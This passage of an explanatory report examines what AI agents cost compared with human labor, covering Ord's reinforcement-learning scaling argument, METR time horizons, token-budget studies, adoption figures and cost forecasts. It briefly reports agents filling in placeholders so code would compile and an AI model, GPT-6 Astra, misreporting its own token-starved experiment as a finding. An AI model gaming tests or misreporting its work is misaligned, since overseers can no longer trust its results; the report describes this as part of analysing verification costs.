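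They also estimated how much of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending. They fitted a trend to the scores of the best-value models, then fitted it again holding the cost of the run constant. The table gives the yearly rise in the logit of the score, the scale they used for their price trends.

| Benchmark | Rise per year | Rise per year at constant cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
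| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| Practice AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

About half of the progress on science questions coincided with higher spending, compared with less than a fifth on software and mathematics. The software figures come from only 13 data points, so they could easily be wrong. On the practice AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run matched one that had cost $1.00 about three months earlier. These benchmarks don't change from year to year, so the extra spending on them can't be due to longer tasks.

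### What an agent costs per hour of human work

METR rates models by time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. As agents take on longer tasks, this raises the question of what a task at a model's time horizon costs per hour of human work it replaces, which Ord examined in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025).

> hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon ÷ hours a person needs for it

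METR keeps its agents running well after they stop improving, so Ord couldn't use its total spending. He instead used a METR chart that plots time horizon against the amount spent. Each model's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

On this reading, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The cost per task rose from about $10 to $240, nearly 25-fold, for work less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of 1.5 hours, while a human engineer cost $120. xAI's Grok 4 was much cheaper, costing $0.40 an hour at its cheapest and $13 where its curve leveled off. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

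Much of that pattern depends on o3 and GPT-5, whose costs METR had estimated from the prices of the older o1. Ord noted that the true costs might be several times lower. By February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord described the result as only "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) also offers a theory of why costs should rise, which doesn't depend on METR's chart. According to Ord, reinforcement learning makes a model somewhat better at a given length of reasoning and teaches it to make good use of much longer reasoning. In one comparison, the useful length grew about 30-fold, and the extra length improved the score more than the training did at a fixed length.

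Ord next argues that more reinforcement learning gives poor returns by itself. The main evidence is the o1 chart described earlier, which relates AIME scores to the computation used per answer, and a matching chart for training computation. The horizontal axes have no numbers, but Ord reads both as logarithmic and covering a factor of about 100.

| What increases 100-fold | Change in AIME score |
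|---|---|
| Computation per answer | About 20% to 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | About 33% to 66% |

The training line is about half as steep as the inference line, so on a logarithmic axis the same gain takes twice as many powers of ten. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference therefore takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

Increasing reinforcement learning was inexpensive at first because developers had used so little of it. Ord suggests that using 10 times as much for o3 as for o1 may have raised the total training computation by only about 9%. xAI's launch chart suggested that reinforcement learning took as much computation as the rest of training for Grok 4. From that point, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that developers will have to get most further gains from longer outputs. They pay for training once and can spread the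 cost over all their customers, but longer outputs cost more on every use.

The figure of 10,000 is rough. A rise from 33% to 66%, taken literally, is slightly more than half the slope, which would make the factor about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart supports Ord's estimate. It shows scores on another version of AIME rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. Both charts come from the same company and cover the same mathematics contest.

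Epoch AI doubts that the ratio will last, because better training methods can change it. In a study of much smaller training runs, a newer method improved scores more than twice as fast as GRPO, a widely used algorithm. Doubling the slope of o1's training line would cut the factor from 10,000 to 100 and remove the disadvantage.

Ord's comparisons also show that training can reduce the inference needed to reach a given score. To match o3's scores, o1 needed about three times as many tokens, and o3 in turn needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on two benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be why progress on AIME and SWE-bench Verified depended less on higher spending, since it doesn't directly raise inference costs. Ord emphasizes that this training makes longer outputs worthwhile. Buyers can therefore spend less to match an old result even when a new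 one requires longer outputs.

In the comments on *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), one reader argued that training raises the highest score a model can reach, because GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 however much inference it used. Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning useful, but said customers still have to pay for that reasoning to get the benefit.

Another reader suggested that reinforcement learning gives poor returns partly because attempts get longer during training. A long attempt uses more computation than a short one but still yields a single right-or-wrong result. If attempts lengthen steadily, 100 times more computation allows only about 10 times as many training steps. Ord calculated that this could account for much of the shallow slope, given some large assumptions. If so, length penalties would reduce training costs as well as customers' bills.

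### Whether the cost lasts

Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's argument, including the claim that on tasks a model can already do, extra inference is often a better use of computation than extra training. Its main objection is that Ord's cost analysis covers only models that were state of the art when they were released. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, replicating the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

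Ord had already considered falling costs in the comments and thought they would limit how fast inference could grow. Many people pay about $1 a day for AI, and Ord doubted that most would ever pay more than about $10, let alone the $1,000 that a thousandfold increase in inference would cost. Once people are paying the most they will accept, the inference behind each request can grow only as fast as efficiency improves, which Ord put at about threefold a year. When a reader replied that customers would pay much more for longer and more valuable tasks, Ord agreed that this might be true in some industries, such as coding.

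For software, the limit seems looser than Ord assumed. The cost of a fixed result has probably fallen 5- to 13-fold a year, so a buyer with a constant budget can afford much more inference each year. Both sides agree that a new ability may be too expensive when it first appears. A task that costs ten times what a buyer will pay becomes affordable after about 17 months if costs fall 5-fold a year, or 11 months if they fall 13-fold.

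### Cost as a share of human cost

Ryan Greenblatt objects that a rising bill doesn't necessarily make AI less affordable. Larger tasks take more work for people as well as agents, so the useful comparison is with the cost of having a person do the same task.

> share of human cost = cost of the agent's work ÷ (hours a person needs × hourly wage)

Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $3 and its successor does a ten-hour task for $30. If a person charges $100 an hour, both models cost 3% as much as the person. Spending per task has risen tenfold, but the cost relative to human labor hasn't changed. If the successor cost $300 instead, it would cost 30% as much as a person, and another tenfold increase in that share would make it three times as expensive as a person. The $300 case is the only one in which progress depends on AI becoming more expensive relative to people, which can't continue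 for long.

Ord's hourly cost is the same measure in different units. Dividing it by a wage of $120 an hour puts GPT-5 at 11% of the human cost on 45-minute tasks and 100% on two-hour tasks. Ord and Greenblatt therefore disagree mostly about the data, and there is a problem with how Ord read the data.

A model's time horizon summarizes its results on tasks of many lengths. Raising the spending limit lengthens the horizon partly because the model can then complete tasks much longer than the horizon. The limit needed to reach a two-hour horizon may therefore reflect the cost of a four-hour task, so dividing it by two would overstate the hourly cost. In METR's public data, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours reportedly cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's interpretation implies that a two-hour task costs about $240.

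Successful attempts at tasks near each recent model's time horizon reportedly cost about 3% of the human price, with no upward trend from one model to the next. With the cost of each task capped at 1/32 of the human price, time horizons reportedly still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as without a cap. These costs are estimates based on total token counts and average prices, and they leave out failed attempts. If half of all attempts failed and failures cost as much as successes, a completed task would cost about 6% of the human price.

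Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree, described earlier, gives a similar result on a much larger task. The table compares its $251 cost with the cost of the human time Epoch AI estimated, assuming a 40-hour week at $100 an hour.

| Estimate of human time | Human cost | Opus 4.7's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $8,000 | 3.1% |
| 17 weeks | $68,000 | 0.4% |

The share would be higher if it included failed attempts or an engineer's time to review the code. Gotree is also an unusually favorable case, since the agent could check its work against the original program. But even ten attempts at this price would cost less than a third of the lower human estimate. The 19-day MirrorCode run cost $2,600, or 5% of the cost of three months of human work, although it didn't necessarily produce a finished program.

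On other tasks, AI has cost far more than human labor. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people can usually solve in minutes.

### Where people are still the better buy

METR uses expenditure-to-score curves to show how costs change as a buyer asks for more, which a single percentage can't do. The curves plot an agent's results and people's results against the money spent. For many tasks today, the agent's curve rises faster at first and flattens sooner. The budget at which the two curves cross is the agent's expenditure horizon. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

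METR (2026) measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Estimates from two of the most active contributors imply about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR then started its agents from a record set in March 2026, when training took 85.56 seconds.

METR spent more than $10,000 and found that the agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. Beyond an agent's horizon, additional money would have achieved more if METR had spent it on people. A $3,000 horizon corresponds to a speedup of about 1.2%, which is what $3,000 of human work would buy, and takes about one second off the record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but repeat tests showed that the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came only from picking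 out lucky runs.

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, because an agent may find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found the easy ones, a second run has little left to find. This fits Ord's account, in which costs climb near a model's limit. Newer models found improvements that older ones couldn't, which shows that the limit is moving.

The dollar figures could be far off. The value of contributors' time is uncertain, and the human estimate is for labor, whereas experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks a more efficient setup would lower the agents' costs without greatly changing their expenditure horizons. It also warns that developers may have trained their models on NanoGPT, which would make the agents look better than they are on new problems.

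### What a larger token budget buys

One score is enough to describe an agent whose results stop improving at a low budget, but a test with a small budget underrates an agent whose results keep improving. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, checked how often this happens by testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

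The main experiment covered three Claude Opus models, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, and three GPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Each model made ten attempts per task, with limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting both input and output. The models summarized their context when it grew too long and could submit up to 999 answers. In half the attempts, they received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

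| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on mathematics and expert knowledge were large but required much larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a budget 78 times as large added 12 points. Scores on the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, rose little, but evaluators already run them with large budgets, which less than doubled here. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, hardly improved with 625 times the budget.

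McFadyen and colleagues conclude that testing with fixed token budgets can increasingly underrate newer models. The best support comes from FrontierMath, where Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving earlier and most later models were still gaining at larger budgets. But that test had only 12 problems, so a few lucky solutions could change the result. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern by generation, and all six models stopped improving early on HealthBench, so the conclusion doesn't apply to every kind of work.

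The researchers also found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and on five they solved the tasks within their reach more reliably. The newer models used fewer output tokens on four, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. These results support Ord's view that newer models get more out of long runs. They also support the reader's argument that training raises a model's limit, because older models couldn't reach the same scores within the same budgets.

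A buyer may gain less than these scores suggest, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. Extra spending is therefore more likely to be worthwhile when a buyer can reliably check the answers, as in software with good tests.

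### How much of Ord's argument survives

Ord's claim that training makes longer outputs more useful has held up well. The 10,000-to-100 ratio is much less reliable. It describes OpenAI's early reasoning models on one mathematics contest, and training methods have changed since, so the ratio shouldn't be used to predict what current models will cost.

The prediction that progress will keep raising the cost of use has a mixed record. When Vals AI tested models on translating whole programs, costs rose across recent Claude Opus models, but GPT-6.1 Sol outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at a much lower cost. In the February discussion, Ord expected developers to return partly to pretraining, which would make them rely less on longer outputs.

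Ord's warning that the best possible performance may be uneconomical still applies near a model's limit, and to open-ended work like the NanoGPT speedrun. For well-specified software with good tests, agents appear to cost a small fraction of what people cost. The evidence is weakest for the largest projects, where the human cost is a guess. Even for gotree, estimates of human time differ by more than a factor of eight.

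## What becomes worth building when tasks get cheaper

When an agent does a job for 3% of what a person would charge, that figure excludes the time people spend explaining the job and checking the result. As models get cheaper, this human time becomes most of the cost. That helps explain why developers who adopt agents write many times as much code but release only slightly more software.

### When an agent is worth using

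A task is worth giving to an agent when it meets two conditions.

> model cost + human time < value of the result
>
> model cost + human time < cost of the best alternative

The model cost is the expected cost per completed task, so it includes the cost of failed attempts. Human time includes both specifying the task and reviewing the result. The alternative could be hiring someone or buying an existing product.

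Suppose building a small internal tool takes $200 of tokens, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours describing it and checking the result.

| Model cost | Engineer's time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | $400 |
| $20 | $200 | $220 |
| $2 | $200 | $202 |

The first tenfold fall in model cost reduces the total cost by 45%, and the second by only 8%. A tool worth $300 becomes worth building after the first fall. A tool worth $150 is never worth building, even with free tokens, because the engineer's time alone costs $200. One engineer can also specify and check only 20 such tools in a 40-hour week, whatever the tokens cost.

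When the model costs $20 and the engineer's time to check its work costs $200, making the model free would save $20, while halving the checking time would save $100. A model that costs four times as much is therefore cheaper overall if its work takes half as long to check, because the total is $180 instead of $220. Benchmark costs don't reflect this saving because benchmarks usually grade answers automatically.

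Checking an AI model's work can take much more human effort than requesting it. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes how Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code to update a five-year-old paper on voting by mail. It gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new paper "with not very much prompting". Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the work by hand, who found a number of errors, including missing data.

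### More attempts

Builders can spend the savings on more attempts at the same task. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the attempts are independent and a reliable check picks out a correct result, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

> success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 83% in five attempts and 97% in ten. After a tenfold fall in model cost, ten attempts cost as much as one did before. On average, a builder who stops at the first success pays even less, because they need 3.2 attempts.

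Real attempts are less independent than this, since a model often repeatedly fails a task for the same reason. In the earlier batch, half the tasks have a 90% chance of success per attempt and half have a 10% chance. Ten attempts at each task would complete 83% of the batch, whereas the formula gives 99.9% for the average success rate of 50%.

A weak check does more damage. Suppose an automated test passes every correct result but also 10% of wrong ones, and the agent makes up to ten attempts, stopping when one passes.

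| Success rate per attempt | Solved with a perfect check | Solved with the weak check | Wrong result accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 80% | 19% |
| 5% | 40% | 27% | 52% |
| 1% | 10% | 6% | 62% |

On the hardest tasks, where extra attempts are most tempting, the builder is about ten times as likely to accept a wrong result as a right one. More attempts don't improve those odds, because each has the same small chance of being right and the same larger chance of being wrong but passing the test. With no check at all, choosing one of the ten results at random would give the same success rate as a single attempt.

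The example overstates how well the test works, because it assumes that wrong results pass only by chance. An agent that can see the test may write code that passes without doing the job, just as the agents in the Bun rewrite filled in placeholders to get their code to compile. Tests also miss errors of judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran without trouble, so a test of it would have passed.

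### More checking and more agents

The savings can also pay for models to check the work. Suppose a model reviewer catches 80% of the wrong results that pass the test, without rejecting any correct ones. At a 5% success rate, the share of accepted results that are correct would rise from 34% to 72%. The gain would be smaller if the reviewer were the same model that did the work and tended to miss the same errors.

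In the internal tool example, two model reviews that each cost as much as writing the tool would raise the model bill from $20 to $60, still less than a third of the original $200. The extra $40 pays for itself if the reviews save the engineer more than 24 minutes. Reviews that only add comments for the engineer to read could raise the total cost.

Builders can also take on bigger projects by running many agents at once, as Carlini, Sumner and Cursor did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization were running 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, total agent time had been less than human time. A growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once.

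Human attention limits this too. If each agent needs ten minutes of a person's time per hour, one person can keep at most six agents busy. OpenAI found that, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what its agents wrote. Agents did take over some support work from people, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers as attendance fell.

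### How spending has grown

The best figures on heavy use come from OpenAI. At the start of 2026, its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that would cost more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Edelman and Emberson, 2026) estimated the recent growth rate in October.

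Use rose outside research as well. OpenAI reports that between November 2025 and June 2026, the median active user's output tokens rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. The research figure implies a doubling about every five weeks. Part of the increase came from staff switching from chatbots to agents, which generate far more tokens per request.

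OpenAI is an unusual buyer because it produces its own tokens and sells the agent its staff use. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes an even more extreme case, that of Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw. Steinberger also works for OpenAI, so his bill may be a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would choose to spend.

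There is less evidence from other companies, but it supports the same conclusion. Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026) covers more than 130,000 developers at 670 companies in the first half of the year. It describes AI spending as "exploding", with AI for the heaviest users now costing about as much as a new hire. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it stands to gain if companies worry about this spending.

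Higher bills have pushed some sellers and buyers to cut costs. The Next Web reports that Anthropic blocked subscribers to its Pro and Max plans from using OpenClaw and similar tools, because agents that make thousands of calls a day cost too much to serve for a flat fee. OpenAI, by contrast, let OpenClaw's users run agents on a $23 monthly subscription. Anthropic now advises using Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks, and Fable 5.2, whose tokens cost twice as much, only for the hardest technical projects.

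Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers that advice reasonable for anyone using a lot of tokens, but thinks that for small jobs it matters more not to have to think hard about which model and effort level to use. The viability condition supports this, since five minutes spent choosing a model at $100 an hour costs about $8, more than many small tasks cost to run.

### Cheaper tasks or better models

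When something gets cheaper, people use more of it, which offsets some of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the cost of a task falls tenfold, a company that runs five times as many tasks halves its spending, but one that runs 20 times as many doubles it.

Lower costs alone probably don't explain growth as fast as OpenAI's. The cost of a fixed software result has been falling 5- to 13-fold a year, or about 13% to 19% a month. If spending doubles in a month while costs fall that fast, the amount of work rises about 2.3- to 2.5-fold. For lower costs alone to explain this, each 1% fall in cost would have to increase use by roughly 4% to 6%, which is a very strong response. OpenAI's researchers also presumably don't pay for their own tokens, so prices affect them only through any limits the company sets.

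The list price of OpenAI's flagship tokens also rose. Because OpenAI values its researchers' use at list prices, its measure of their spending rises when they switch to a more expensive model, even if they use the same number of tokens.

This could account for much of the summer's increase. In OpenAI's chart, the median researcher's daily spending stayed at about $150 to $165 into July, then climbed to around $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the climb began when staff got access to the model that became Astra. If researchers moved entirely from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and OpenAI valued each at its list price, the 2.5-fold price difference alone would raise daily spending from $160 to $400. A 50% increase in token use would then bring it to $600. The guess is uncertain, partly because OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments on August 7, in the middle of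 the climb.

The departmental figures avoid this problem because they count tokens instead of dollars, and they still show very fast growth. Better models are a plausible cause. OpenAI used a model to classify the results of its researchers' tasks and found that success rates generally rose between January and July, on both short and long tasks. Researchers also gave agents longer and more complex work. Better tools, habit and a large increase in the computing capacity available to researchers probably contributed too.

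Better models and lower costs can't be fully separated, because a model that succeeds more often also makes each completed task cheaper and leaves fewer failed results to review. The cleanest test would be a change in price without a change in model. This happened when Claude Sonnet 5's launch discount ended in September, so usage figures from before and after would be useful evidence.

Some of the extra use goes to work that nobody would have done by hand. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's accepted changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved,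 because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### More code than software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's records to see when each one adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together.

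| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The increase in output shrinks at each stage toward a finished product. Interactive agents by themselves raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

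Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and a high one would mean either can easily replace the other.

A simplified version of their model shows how severe this limit is. Suppose a stage of production starts with equal contributions from code and human effort, and human effort stays fixed. Doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. These percentages depend on the assumed equal starting shares, but at this elasticity the gain has a ceiling whatever the shares.

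More apps haven't meant more use, either. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of these apps aren't very good or people need more time to discover them.

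The study leaves out most software that companies build for internal use, where a tool with three users can be worth its cost. It also counts releases without measuring how much each one improved the software. Developers may adopt an agent just as they start a busy project. The researchers matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and found no such effect for coding tools without AI, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The data end in early 2026, before the most capable current models came out.

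### Work that almost passes

Newer models' work still needs review. Hong and colleagues gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but staff would have had to reject or revise every result.

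In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested two newer models and four others. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

A result that meets 65% of the criteria saves less than 65% of the work, because someone still has to find what's wrong and fix it. If that takes as long as doing the task from scratch, the model has saved no time, however little it cost. The savings can jump once a model's results are good enough to use with little or no review. For example, Epoch AI has partly automated a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try.

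Epoch AI then removed the charting task from the test. That makes sense for a test of what models can't yet do, but the average score then leaves out the work they already do well. The test also covers one research organization, whose open-ended tasks are harder to check than most software. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment.

### Cheap projects and newly possible ones

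Some projects become worthwhile because prices fall, and others because models become more capable. A project has become cheap if an earlier model could do it at a higher cost, and has become possible if earlier models failed even with a large budget and a good way to check the results.

What is worth building depends on how many attempts a builder can afford. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a builder needs 230 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. At $20 each, those attempts would cost $4,600, or $460 after a tenfold price cut. A better model with a 30% success rate would need only seven attempts for the same chance, or $140 at the old price. If the check on results is weak, the older model may be useless at any price, because wrong results would pass long before a right one appeared.

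Earlier Claude models had fallen short on Carlini's C compiler, which makes it one of the clearer cases of a project that became possible. Within months, GPT-6.1 Sol could translate whole programs as well as Claude Opus 5 does, for far less money. For most of the other large projects, nobody knows whether an earlier model could have finished the work with a larger budget.

Mowshowitz argues that Fable 5.2's results on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, are enough to show that it can do previously impossible work. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects to a professional standard, compared with about 21% for Opus 5.5. A gain that large probably includes some new abilities, but the completion rate can also rise because a model succeeds more reliably at projects its predecessor sometimes completed. Giving Opus 5.5 several attempts at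 each project that only Fable 5.2 completed would help show how much of the gain comes from new abilities.

Cheaper tokens matter most for small, low-value jobs that take little human time, such as one-off scripts and extra tests. The strongest models are worth their price when success is valuable enough, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2. They built their benchmark around fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology. In those fields an undetected mistake can cost far more than the tokens, so a builder may reasonably spend much of the saving from cheaper tokens on checking.

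## Forecasting from token and cost trends

A forecast of what AI work will cost has to specify whether the work stays the same or grows as models improve. Projects that current models can already finish will probably get much cheaper each year. The longest project a model can finish changes from year to year, and its price could rise or fall.

### The cost of a fixed project

Carlini's C compiler cost about $20,000 in February 2026. If the cost of a fixed result falls by a factor of k each year, the price of repeating such a project is

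> future cost = current cost ÷ k^years

The evidence on software most strongly supports a 5- to 13-fold fall per year. The table also includes a threefold fall, in case progress slows.

| Annual fall (k) | After one year | After two years | After three years | Wait until it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | $6,700 | $2,200 | $740 | 33 months |
| 5× | $4,000 | $800 | $160 | 22 months |
| 10× | $2,000 | $200 | $20 | 16 months |
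| 13× | $1,500 | $120 | $9 | 14 months |

An error in the annual rate compounds. From the same starting point, a price that falls threefold a year will be 11 times higher after two years than one that falls tenfold a year, and 37 times higher after three. A company that plans to commission 1,000 such programs in two years should therefore be ready to pay between $200,000 and $2.2 million. If it budgeted only for the fivefold rate, it could pay almost three times as much as it expected.

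Dates are easier to forecast than prices. Going from a threefold to a tenfold annual fall only halves the wait for a $1,000 program.

The spread also matters less when people do much of the work. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 20 hours specifying and checking the program. The total cost after two years is then $4,200 at the threefold rate, $2,800 at the fivefold rate and $2,200 at the tenfold rate.

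These rates come mostly from benchmark tasks that cost a few dollars each, and nobody has tracked the price of a finished compiler over time. They also apply to the cheapest model that can do the job, so a buyer who stays with the original model would save little.

### The cost of the longest feasible task

Projecting the price of the longest task also requires h, the factor by which time horizons grow each year, and a, the exponent relating a task's cost to its length. A task ten times as long costs 10^a times as much.

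> annual change in the cost of the longest task = h^a ÷ k

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizons METR measures now double about every 3.6 months. That is 3.3 doublings a year, or roughly tenfold growth, so h is about 10.

| Annual fall in the cost of a fixed task (k) | Change in the longest task's cost, a = 1 | Change in the longest task's cost, a = 1.3 |
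|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3× | 6.7× |
| 5× | 2× | 4× |
| 10× | No change | 2× |
| 13× | 0.8× | 1.5× |

An exponent of 1 means that cost rises in proportion to length. The exponent could be higher because agents reread their context. In the earlier example at Fable 5.2's prices, going from 100 turns to 200 raised the input cost from $4.08 to $12.02. If half the new text on each turn is the model's own output, the output cost rises from $4 to $8, and the total from about $8 to $20. Twice as many turns then cost 2.5 times as much, which gives an exponent of 1.3. Compaction and subagents would bring the exponent closer to 1.

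In every case in the table, task length rises tenfold and cost rises by less, so the agent gets cheaper per hour of human work it replaces. In past data, however, successful attempts at tasks near each recent model's time horizon reportedly cost about 3% of the human price, with no clear trend. If that share stays level, the cost of the longest task rises as fast as its length, which is tenfold a year at the current pace measured by METR.

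The formula probably underestimates the cost because k describes tasks that several generations of models can do, and cheap models have had time to catch up. Only the newest models can do the longest tasks, so buyers must pay those models' prices. The table is therefore better read as an optimistic case.

METR's longest time horizon for a public model is now about 27 hours. If the model costs 3% as much as a person paid $100 an hour, a 27-hour task costs about $80. A year later, the longest task would take a person 270 hours. It would cost about $160 if k is 5 and a is 1, or $810 if the model still costs 3% as much as a person. Both forecasts are far below the $27,000 a person would charge, but they differ by a factor of five.

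### How METR measures the trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon after timing skilled people on a large set of tasks. Most are problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human time for most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of people's successful attempts. METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results.

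> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, H is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%. If b were 1, the model would reach 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long as H, so buyers who need reliable results should plan for tasks much shorter than H.

On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the time horizon at which GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on average, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group, so a second attempt will rescue fewer than half the failures.

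METR also warns that its estimates of how long tasks take humans fit a new hire or freelancer better than someone who already knows the project. An experienced employee might do a "two-hour" task much faster, which would raise the agent's cost relative to that employee's. The tasks are tidier than most real work, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones.

The choice of period changes h more than any of these details. The first three rows below come from METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last column assumes k = 5 and a = 1.

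| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year (h) | Change in the longest task's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 0.7× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 1.4× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 3.5× |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10× | 2× |

The cost of the longest task falls by 28% a year if the oldest trend continues, but more than triples each year if the fastest does. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in the January update, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model hadn't changed.

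Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated how long the others take. It considered time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on that set. Kinniment and colleagues' newer set includes longer tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human task-completion times affect METR's results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that size would shift a forecast date by just over four months. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

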